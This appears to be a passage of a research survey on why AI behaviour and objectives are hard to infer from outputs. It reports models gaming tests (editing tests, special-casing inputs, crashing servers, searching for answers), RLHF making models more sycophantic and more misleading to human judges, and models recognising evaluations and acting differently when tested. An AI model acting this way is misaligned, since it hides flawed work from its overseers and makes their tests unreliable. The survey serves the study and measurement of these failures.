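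GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold, scoring 0.569, and last at the 99% threshold, scoring 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the cases people choose to give them.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the best of the eight models, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392, and the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. Dividing by the highest possible total also largely removes GPT-4's advantage of making fewer mistakes. With α at 99, the score mostly measures how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. For all eight models, people gave those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right. So they were about as bad at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes as the other models', but the study doesn't show that they would have been better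 off with Alpaca.

People make similar mistakes about choices that have no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic decisions, such as how much risk to take, and then paid them a bonus for accurately predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. For every decision, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen. People with more experience of such systems were no more accurate.

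He and his colleagues also show in a mathematical model that these errors can lead people to delegate too much. Improving the AI can make some users worse off if they respond by handing over decisions they should have kept.

Experience may not help people predict a model's answers, partly because they expect an AI's abilities to be correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it.

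### Whether models forecast better

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared several ways of forecasting a model's behaviour on nine sets of tests. One set measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user disputes it, and the forecaster has to predict in which school subjects this will happen more often. The study covered twelve model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between forecasts and behaviour, and 0 means no linear relation.

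| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own prediction, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Another model's prediction, from the first model's past results | 0.28 |
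| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general, and they also understated their own harmful behaviour. The best forecast used only observations of other models. This works when models share habits. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking, but −0.09 on one of the two tests of whether agents break the policies they have been given, where models differ much more. So watching other agents may help little in predicting how a particular agent will behave on a long job.

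### What knowing the training objective adds

McCoy and colleagues predicted their results from the training objective, so a forecaster who knows that objective can do better than one who judges by how hard a task is for people. They could also predict which mistakes the models would make. When they put an unlikely word such as "owl" in a sentence, both models produced the likely word more often than the correct one.

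*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) similarly found that people predicted an algorithm's behaviour better the closer their idea of its objective was to the real one. The difficulty was working out the objective. For algorithms designed to make their objective easy to understand, 61% of participants had a highly or completely accurate idea of it, compared with fewer than 1% for the other algorithms.

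Predicting a model's answers exactly requires knowing its training data as well as its objective. Among shift ciphers, a shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web sample, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues could only suggest, as an explanation, that GPT-4's training text differed from their sample.

Combining several kinds of training makes a model's answers even harder to predict. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues left training on human preferences out of their analysis, reasoning that next-word prediction makes up much more of the training. After testing o1, they concluded that a full analysis must consider every kind of training a system has had.

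Different kinds of training can have opposite effects. Next-word prediction should make a model worse at rare ciphers, and rewards for correct answers should make it better at them. The o1 results fit a mixture of the two, but a forecaster who knows both objectives still can't tell how hard an item has to be before the effect of next-word prediction shows. That depends on how much of each kind of training the model had and on which examples, and developers often keep this private. For example, McCoy and colleagues had to assume that o1's training included next-word prediction.

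Answers are also hard to predict because later training acts on habits left by earlier training. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes this in Qwen3-8B, an open model that can answer directly or reason at length first. The researchers rewarded it only for correct final answers, but its direct answers became more like its longer reasoning.

One possible cause is the way the training compares answers. The model answers each question five times, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the average of the five, divided by their standard deviation. A correct answer gets a weight of +1.79 if it is the only correct one but +0.45 if four are correct, so a correct answer to a hard question counts about four times as much as one to an easy question. Overall, these weights favoured answers that looked more like long reasoning, although the reward took no account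 of style. To predict this, someone would have needed to know which habits the model already had and which of them tended to accompany correct answers.

The reviewing agent's next job, four hundred files in an unusual programming language, raises both problems. Next-word prediction gave the agent little practice with the language, and rewards for correct code may or may not have made up for that. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 80 programming problems in common and very rare languages. The top models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the rare languages, even with feedback on failed attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and human programmers struggle with them too. From these results, a user would expect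 worse reviews of the four hundred files, but wouldn't know whether the agent will miss one flaw in ten or nine in ten. To find out, someone would have to test the agent on files in that language with known flaws.

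## Why can work look correct when the objective is wrong?

Even if the reviewing agent finds nearly all the known flaws in the developer's test files, it may still have the wrong objective. The test may not include a case where the right and wrong objectives lead to different results, the grader may have missed flaws in work it approved during training, or the agent may have found a way to pass the test without doing the review.

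### Objectives that agree on every case so far

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so fetching the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

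They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: in new conditions an agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than the training reward. To separate this from an ordinary loss of ability, they compare two explanations of a recorded run τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over rewards R of P(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over fixed policies d of P(τ | d) × prior(d)

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares two probabilities for an agent's run. The first assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward or other, and the second assumes that it is following an arbitrary policy with no goal. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and the first probability is, on average, higher. The paper calculates these probabilities only for a small grid world. For CoinRun, it proposes a likely objective and tests it. "Go to the wall" would also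 have explained the behaviour, but further experiments favoured "go right".

The wrong objective doesn't have to match the right one perfectly in training. In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them helped agents open more chests. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned no reward.

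A similar problem arises with medical images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its score was the probability that it ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

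The network could do well on the first test partly by recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking X-rays by institution alone scored 0.861. A separate network identified where an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), notes that the metal markers showing left and right often differed by site. When tested on X-rays from one institution at a time, where recognising the hospital couldn't help, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

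Zech and colleagues also tested the cause directly by building training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate but dividing the cases differently between the two institutions. When one institution's rate was about ten times the other's, the network did better on new X-rays from those institutions, but worse on X-rays from Indiana, than a network trained on equal rates. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise, and the researchers couldn't rule out other differences between hospitals. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar problem with COVID-19 models, which lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

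Developers often test a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data. This shows whether the model has only memorised its examples, but the held-out data contains the same coincidences as the training data, so a network that relies partly on recognising hospitals will still pass.

### Approval and the flaws it misses

Suppose the reviewing agent writes 100 reports, and 30 are flawed because the agent left files unread. The grader accepts all 70 sound reports and 20% of the flawed ones, so 6 of the 76 accepted reports are flawed. Training on the grader's approval might then make the flaws harder to see, so the grader accepts 60% of the flawed reports.

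| | Flawed reports | Flawed reports accepted | All reports accepted | Flawed share of accepted reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 6 | 76 | 8% |
| Flaws become harder to see | 30 | 18 | 88 | 20% |
| Flaws become harder to see, but rarer | 20 | 12 | 92 | 13% |

In the second row, acceptance has risen from 76% to 88% although the work is no better. In the third row, the work has improved, but someone who relies on the accepted reports is still worse off than before training.

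Whether approval training has this effect depends on which outputs earn approval. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general condition. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training used for InstructGPT.) In an idealised version of this training:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a fault more common exactly when outputs with the fault have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than outputs without it. Here, β sets how strongly training favours high rewards.

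To apply this to the reports, suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 for each report it accepts and 0 for each it rejects. If the agent can write a sound report on every job, and its flaws are spread evenly over the jobs, strong training leaves only the kinds of report that the grader accepted. About 8% of reports would then be flawed, down from 30%, but the grader would no longer catch any of the remaining flaws.

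The result is worse if 30 of the 100 jobs are so hard that every report the agent can write on them is flawed. Training can then only replace flaws the grader notices with flaws it misses. A β of about 1.8 makes each accepted report six times as likely relative to a rejected one, which raises the acceptance rate on those jobs from 20% to 60%, as in the second row. So approval training is most likely to hide flaws on tasks the model can't do well.

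Selecting for high scores can also increase flaws that graders reward. Shapira and colleagues studied *sycophancy*, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tested, publicly available reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and reduced it on the others.

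In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its mistakes harder for people to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried both a reward model built for the task and a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because people checking programs had also relied on a few simple tests.

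People then judged whether outputs were correct, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
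| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, judges approved more of the models' work, but its correctness barely changed. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some incorrect programs passed every test the judges wrote.

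The question-answering results now look like much weaker evidence about ordinary approval training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the training code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training mostly rewarded arguments that sounded good.

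Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had ended at about 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered. Even then, they didn't see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell, so some of the other changes must have mattered too. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with people.

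In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers stood by their claim, saying that shortened inputs are common in training and that real graders often have no time to check long documents. Some real graders certainly can't check the work, and the user with four hundred files may be one of them. But a model that can't see most of the passage is in the same position as the agent with 30 impossible jobs, so the experiment is better evidence about that situation than about approval training in general.

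In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small Qwen3 models only for changing a listener's belief, regardless of whether their claims were true. With a stubborn listener, the larger model's average effect on belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86. In one test, the number of invented claims per conversation rose from about one to more than six. This is an extreme case, since ordinary graders penalise some falsehoods.

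### Passing tests without doing the work

A confident tone doesn't affect the result of an automatic test, but a model may still be able to pass the test without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests for coding problems to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so a correct program had to fail, and any pass meant the agent had cheated.

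GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks that were based on real software projects and made impossible by changing one expected test result. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems changed in the same way. Some agents edited the tests after being told not to, and others wrote code that treated the test cases differently from other inputs. Few ordinary tasks are impossible, so these figures don't measure how often agents cheat in normal use.

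Government evaluators have found cheating on solvable tasks too. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On two public benchmarks, each type of cheating produced a successful solution in 0.1% to 0.3% of logs. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark the figure was 4.8%, because agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. These figures are lower bounds. According to a background page from NIST, the centre's parent agency, the evaluators counted any solution that defeated the evaluation's purpose, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. The figures therefore measure how far test scores can mislead but don't show what the models' objectives were.

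In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1% in the cybersecurity tests. That rate isn't directly comparable with the American figures, which include only successful solutions.

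*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating on five benchmarks generally became more common across successive models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Some of the rise may be due to differences in the models' access to the internet and project histories. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui removed the answers from the test environment, but nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers.

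Tests can also miss bad work when nobody has tried to cheat. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gaps tended to be largest on the largest programs, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

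Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling this whole gap reward hacking. One agent clearly gamed the tests by replacing a compiler with a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an agent may also fail to make features work together because it doesn't know how. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures came from lack of ability. SpecBench is good evidence that visible tests overstate a program's quality, but weaker evidence of a wrong objective.

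### How far better graders and varied training help

Developers can respond by training on more varied cases, and sometimes a little variety is enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere. Training on X-rays with equal pneumonia rates removed any detectable drop in performance in Indiana, although there were too few cases there to rule out a modest drop.

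Other cases need much more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. The agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

Developers also have to guess which coincidence in training to remove. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A developer who hadn't thought to separate colour from shape would have had no reason to include that choice in training.

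Better graders help too. Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests that a model may learn to be right, rather than merely persuasive, when it and its grader can both see the evidence. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They haven't tested the penalty in training. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

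Zhong and colleagues measured several ways to reduce cheating on tests:

- **Stricter instructions.** Telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any contradiction, instead of simply to pass the tests, reduced cheating from 92% to 1% on short problems. On the software projects, stricter instructions reduced it only from 66% to 54%.
- **Restricted access.** Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved performance and stopped some of the cheating.
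- **A way to stop.** Letting agents end the task by asking for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating on the software projects from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Instructions alone can be a weak constraint on a model's behavior. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five mostly small models 148 hard programming tasks. Without seeing the tests, the models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks on the first attempt. With all the tests in the prompt, they solved 37.2% to 54.7%, including runs where the researchers had told them not to use the tests.

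If a developer improves the grader for the forty-file reviews so that it detects unread files, training should produce fewer reports with that flaw. But training will still favour any flaws the grader misses, and the developer will miss them too if they use the same grader for the final evaluation.

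## What can outputs prove about an objective?

Even if the developer repairs the grader so that it never misses a flaw, and then collects as many reports as they like, they might still not learn the reviewing agent's task objective. More reports help if the developer has too few, but not if two objectives lead to the same report on every job in the sample.

Statisticians call an unknown quantity *identifiable* if no two of its possible values would produce the same data in the same proportions. Suppose someone wants to know the weights of two objects but can only weigh them together. If the total is 10 kilograms, the objects could weigh 4 and 6 or 1 and 9, and weighing them together again won't help. Weighing one of them alone would settle it. Similarly, an objective is identifiable if every rival objective would lead to different behaviour somewhere in the evidence. The reviewing agent's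 objective isn't identifiable from reports on short files with known flaws.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers met this problem long before language models, in inverse reinforcement learning. This field tries to recover a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards could explain a given *policy*, a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, and found that a large set of rewards fits the same policy.

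Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, A and B, and can stay or switch at each step. It always goes to B and stays there. If each room gives a fixed reward per step, this policy is optimal whenever B's reward is at least as high as A's. The rewards for A and B could be 0 and 1, 0 and 100, or −3 and 2. They could also both be zero, because then all behaviour is equally good. Watching the agent for longer would not rule out any of these possibilities, because it always does the same thing.

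The general condition, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate in a slightly different form, is that for every action a:

P_policy × W ≥ P_a × W

Here W lists the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards, with later rewards counting for less. P_policy and P_a give the chances of moving from one situation to another under the policy and under action a. The inequalities mean that the agent never gains by taking some other action once and then returning to its policy. Because W depends linearly on the rewards, the rewards that satisfy these inequalities form a region, which always includes zero reward in every situation.

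Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what the agent would do in any situation. The rest matters when conditions change. If entering room B starts to carry a small penalty, an agent with rewards of 0 and 1 may stop going there, while an agent with rewards of 0 and 100 still goes.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose better actions more often, but not always. Even perfect knowledge of such an agent's policy, the probability that it takes each action in each situation, doesn't fully determine its reward. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, the reward consists of 40 numbers, but the policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The 10 missing numbers concern how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate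 reward and how much from where it leads.

### Ability and objective together

These results assume that the agent is good at achieving its objective, or fails only in a known way. If it may fail in unknown ways, many more explanations fit its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions. They showed that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

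Suppose the reviewing agent reads the first 25 files closely and skims the other 15. All of these pairs fit:

| What the agent is after | How it turns that into action |
|---|---|
| A thorough review | Competently, except that it loses track on long jobs |
| A report that the grader accepts | Competently |
| The least thorough review possible | As in the first row, but it acts on the opposite of what it wants |
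| Nothing | It follows this routine whatever it wants |
| Taking exactly the steps it took | It always takes the step that pays most at once |
| Avoiding exactly the steps it took | It always takes the step that pays least at once |

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the last three rows, absurd as they look. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be used to generate it, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The programs for the absurd pairs are barely longer than that. Stating that the system follows a routine and has no goal adds almost nothing to the description of the routine. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the third row, adds about two minus signs.

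A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify where the agent falls short and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann, who were writing about people, note that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An account of human preferences would have to include such details. They argue that sensible explanations are longer but don't prove it, and the whole result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. They conclude that inferring what someone wants requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable, and that observation alone can't supply them.

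People often make such assumptions, including researchers who test models. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume in their test for misalignment that a model isn't trying to do what the user wants if it can do better and can tell that the user wants better.

The result is less troubling for someone who only wants to predict a model. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent will do in every situation. Pairs that agree in every situation give the same predictions, so the observer doesn't need to choose between them. The choice would matter again if the developer made the agent more capable. An agent that loses track on long jobs should then write better reviews, while one whose objective is an accepted report may just write more convincing ones. But a user has seen the agent in only a few situations, which is a more basic problem.

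### A theorem about tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies identifiability to tests of language models. The model sees the conversation so far and perhaps also a cue that goes with being tested, such as a standard phrase in the system prompt. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The tester sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
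2. The possible objectives include some that make behaviour depend on the cue.
3. Two different objectives lead to the same behaviour in all the tested conversations, but to different behaviour in some others.

Then no test that uses only those conversations can tell the two objectives apart. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes out the probability of a whole transcript:

P(transcript) = average over cues of the product, over all turns, of P(tester's message) × P(model's response)

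The tester's messages follow the same script whichever objective the model has, and by assumption 3, the model's responses have the same probabilities under both objectives. So each transcript is as likely under one objective as under the other, and so is any score calculated from the transcripts. Seeing the score therefore doesn't help a tester guess the objective.

Assumption 3 comes close to assuming the conclusion, because if two objectives agree on everything the tester sees, the tester can't separate them. The proof doesn't need the cue. The CoinRun agents that ran to the right-hand wall satisfy the assumption without recognising any test, because on every training level they behaved like an agent after the coin. A developer needs to know whether such a pair of objectives exists for a particular model and set of tests, and how likely the bad one is, but the theorem doesn't help with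 either question.

It also rules out only certainty. No finite number of sums can prove that a calculator adds correctly, since a device could get exactly those sums right and others wrong. People still trust calculators because nobody has a reason to build such a device and ordinary faults would soon show up. Santos-Grueiro likewise calls behavioural tests indispensable for measuring ability, and doesn't claim that a model that passes them is deceiving anyone.

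The cue does make the problem harder to solve with more testing. Without a cue, a tester who tries the right request will see the difference, but a cue lets a model respond to the same request differently in tests and in use. Santos-Grueiro simulated this with agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. The first agent always avoids the lava, and the second does so only where it sees plenty of guardrails. Every test layout had guardrails, and across 100,000 runs the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In layouts that stood for real use, guardrails were present only half the time, and the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A few test layouts without guardrails would have exposed the difference.

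Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to respond one way when told in its prompt that it was being tested and another way when told that it was in real use. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one.

### How far behaviour can differ

The same paper puts a limit on how much a cue can change behaviour. Let V be the difference in behaviour between testing and use, measured as the largest gap in probability for any kind of output. Let I be the information that everything the model sees carries about which of the two it is in. If testing and use are equally likely beforehand, then:

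V ≤ √(2I)

I is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0 if the model's input gives no information about the situation and about 0.69 if the input always identifies it. The limit on V holds because the model's response can depend on the situation only through its input, so the response can't carry more than I nats of information about the situation. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on V.

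If I is 0.02 nats, V is at most √0.04, or 0.2, so a fault that appears in 1% of test outputs could appear in up to 21% of outputs in use. A weak cue is enough to allow this. Suppose the model gets a single hint that points to "test" or "use" and is right a certain share of the time, and the model misbehaves whenever the hint points to "use".

| How often the hint is right | I, in nats | Upper limit on V | Actual V |
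|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.64 | None (the formula gives more than 1) | 0.98 |

In the first row, the model misbehaves in 60% of real tasks and 40% of tests, and this difference of 20 percentage points is almost exactly the largest the formula allows. Weak hints also add up. Ten independent hints that are each right 60% of the time carry up to 0.2 nats of information, which raises the limit on the difference to 63 percentage points.

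The formula covers the worst case, so a model might recognise every test and still behave the same. In a second paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro restates the formula to say that the difference in expected harm is at most √(2I) times the largest possible harm. The formula explains why small cues matter, but it can't be used to certify a model, and Santos-Grueiro concedes that I is generally intractable to calculate for long interactions.

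### Whether models recognise tests

Nobody can calculate I exactly, but researchers can check whether models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model on how well it ranked tests above real conversations, using the same measure as for the X-ray network, on which guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

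A score of 0.89 means that at some cut-off the model flags tests at least 53 percentage points more often than real conversations. If it acted on those judgements, V could be at least 0.53 for this set of transcripts. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show whether models distinguish tests from real conversations while working. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. The models also tended to rate conversations with Claude as more real, whichever model was judging, so the scores depend partly on which models' conversations the researchers chose.

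Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

A tester can't rely on a model to say when it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models. In every model, a simple measure of that activity separated test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the internal measure barely predicted which outputs would show such a sign.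 The test and real prompts came from different collections, so the measure may partly have picked up differences in subject or style.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real tasks. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken view of the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was not. So a test can make a model look worse than it is, and a model's guess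 about what the test measures may matter more than whether it thinks it is being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 behaved much better when told it was being tested, which is the effect people usually worry about. In an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, the model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. They don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

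*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged awareness of being tested to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These judgements came from a model reading evidence about internal activity. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't tell how far to correct the audit's results.

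### What a clean record is worth

Outputs can still change how likely a wrong objective is, even if they can't rule it out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the reviewing agent has a wrong objective, and that this objective would show itself on 1 task in 1,000. The developer then checks n outputs, chosen at random from the same kinds of task, and finds nothing wrong. By Bayes' rule:

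P(wrong objective | n clean outputs) = 0.05 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.95)

A wrong objective of this kind would produce 1,000 clean outputs in a row with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Seeing that many therefore lowers the probability that the objective is wrong from 5% to about 1.9%, perhaps a smaller drop than people expect.

The calculation assumes that the sample includes divergent cases at the same rate as real use. If the sample includes none, because the tester uses only short files or because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the right and wrong objectives would both produce a clean record. The probability then stays at 5% however many outputs the developer checks. A developer who doesn't know whether the sample matches real use or contains no divergent cases might split the 5% equally between the two possibilities.

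| Clean outputs | Shows on 1 test task in 1,000 | Never shows in tests | Developer gives each half the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | Below 0.001% | 5% | 2.6% |

In the last column, more tests of the same kind soon stop helping. The clean outputs have almost ruled out an objective that shows in tests, so nearly all the remaining 2.6% belongs to an objective that these tests can't detect.

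An imperfect grader also weakens the evidence. If it catches only 80% of divergent outputs, 1,000 apparently clean reports lower the 5% probability to 2.3% instead of 1.9%. But a single divergent output could outweigh thousands of clean ones if an ordinary mistake can't explain it.

### Choosing better evidence

A tester can create cases where the possible objectives lead to different behavior, instead of waiting for such cases to turn up at random. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x carries a reward, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller one, and the agent passes through y whenever it is on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y must carry some reward, and the distances give an idea of how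 much.

In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the highest reward was 10, the best method that used only one maze was still wrong by more than 5 on its worst square. An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads can do far better:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of situations, and keep the winners until only the best situation is left. Find the worst in the same way.
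2. For every other situation, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst.
3. Adjust the odds of each gamble until the agent is indifferent. The odds then show where that situation lies between worst and best.

Each round can test many situations at once and halves what remains unknown, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. With 1,000 situations and an allowed error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 27 rounds are enough. Cao and colleagues prove that, for the agents they study, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

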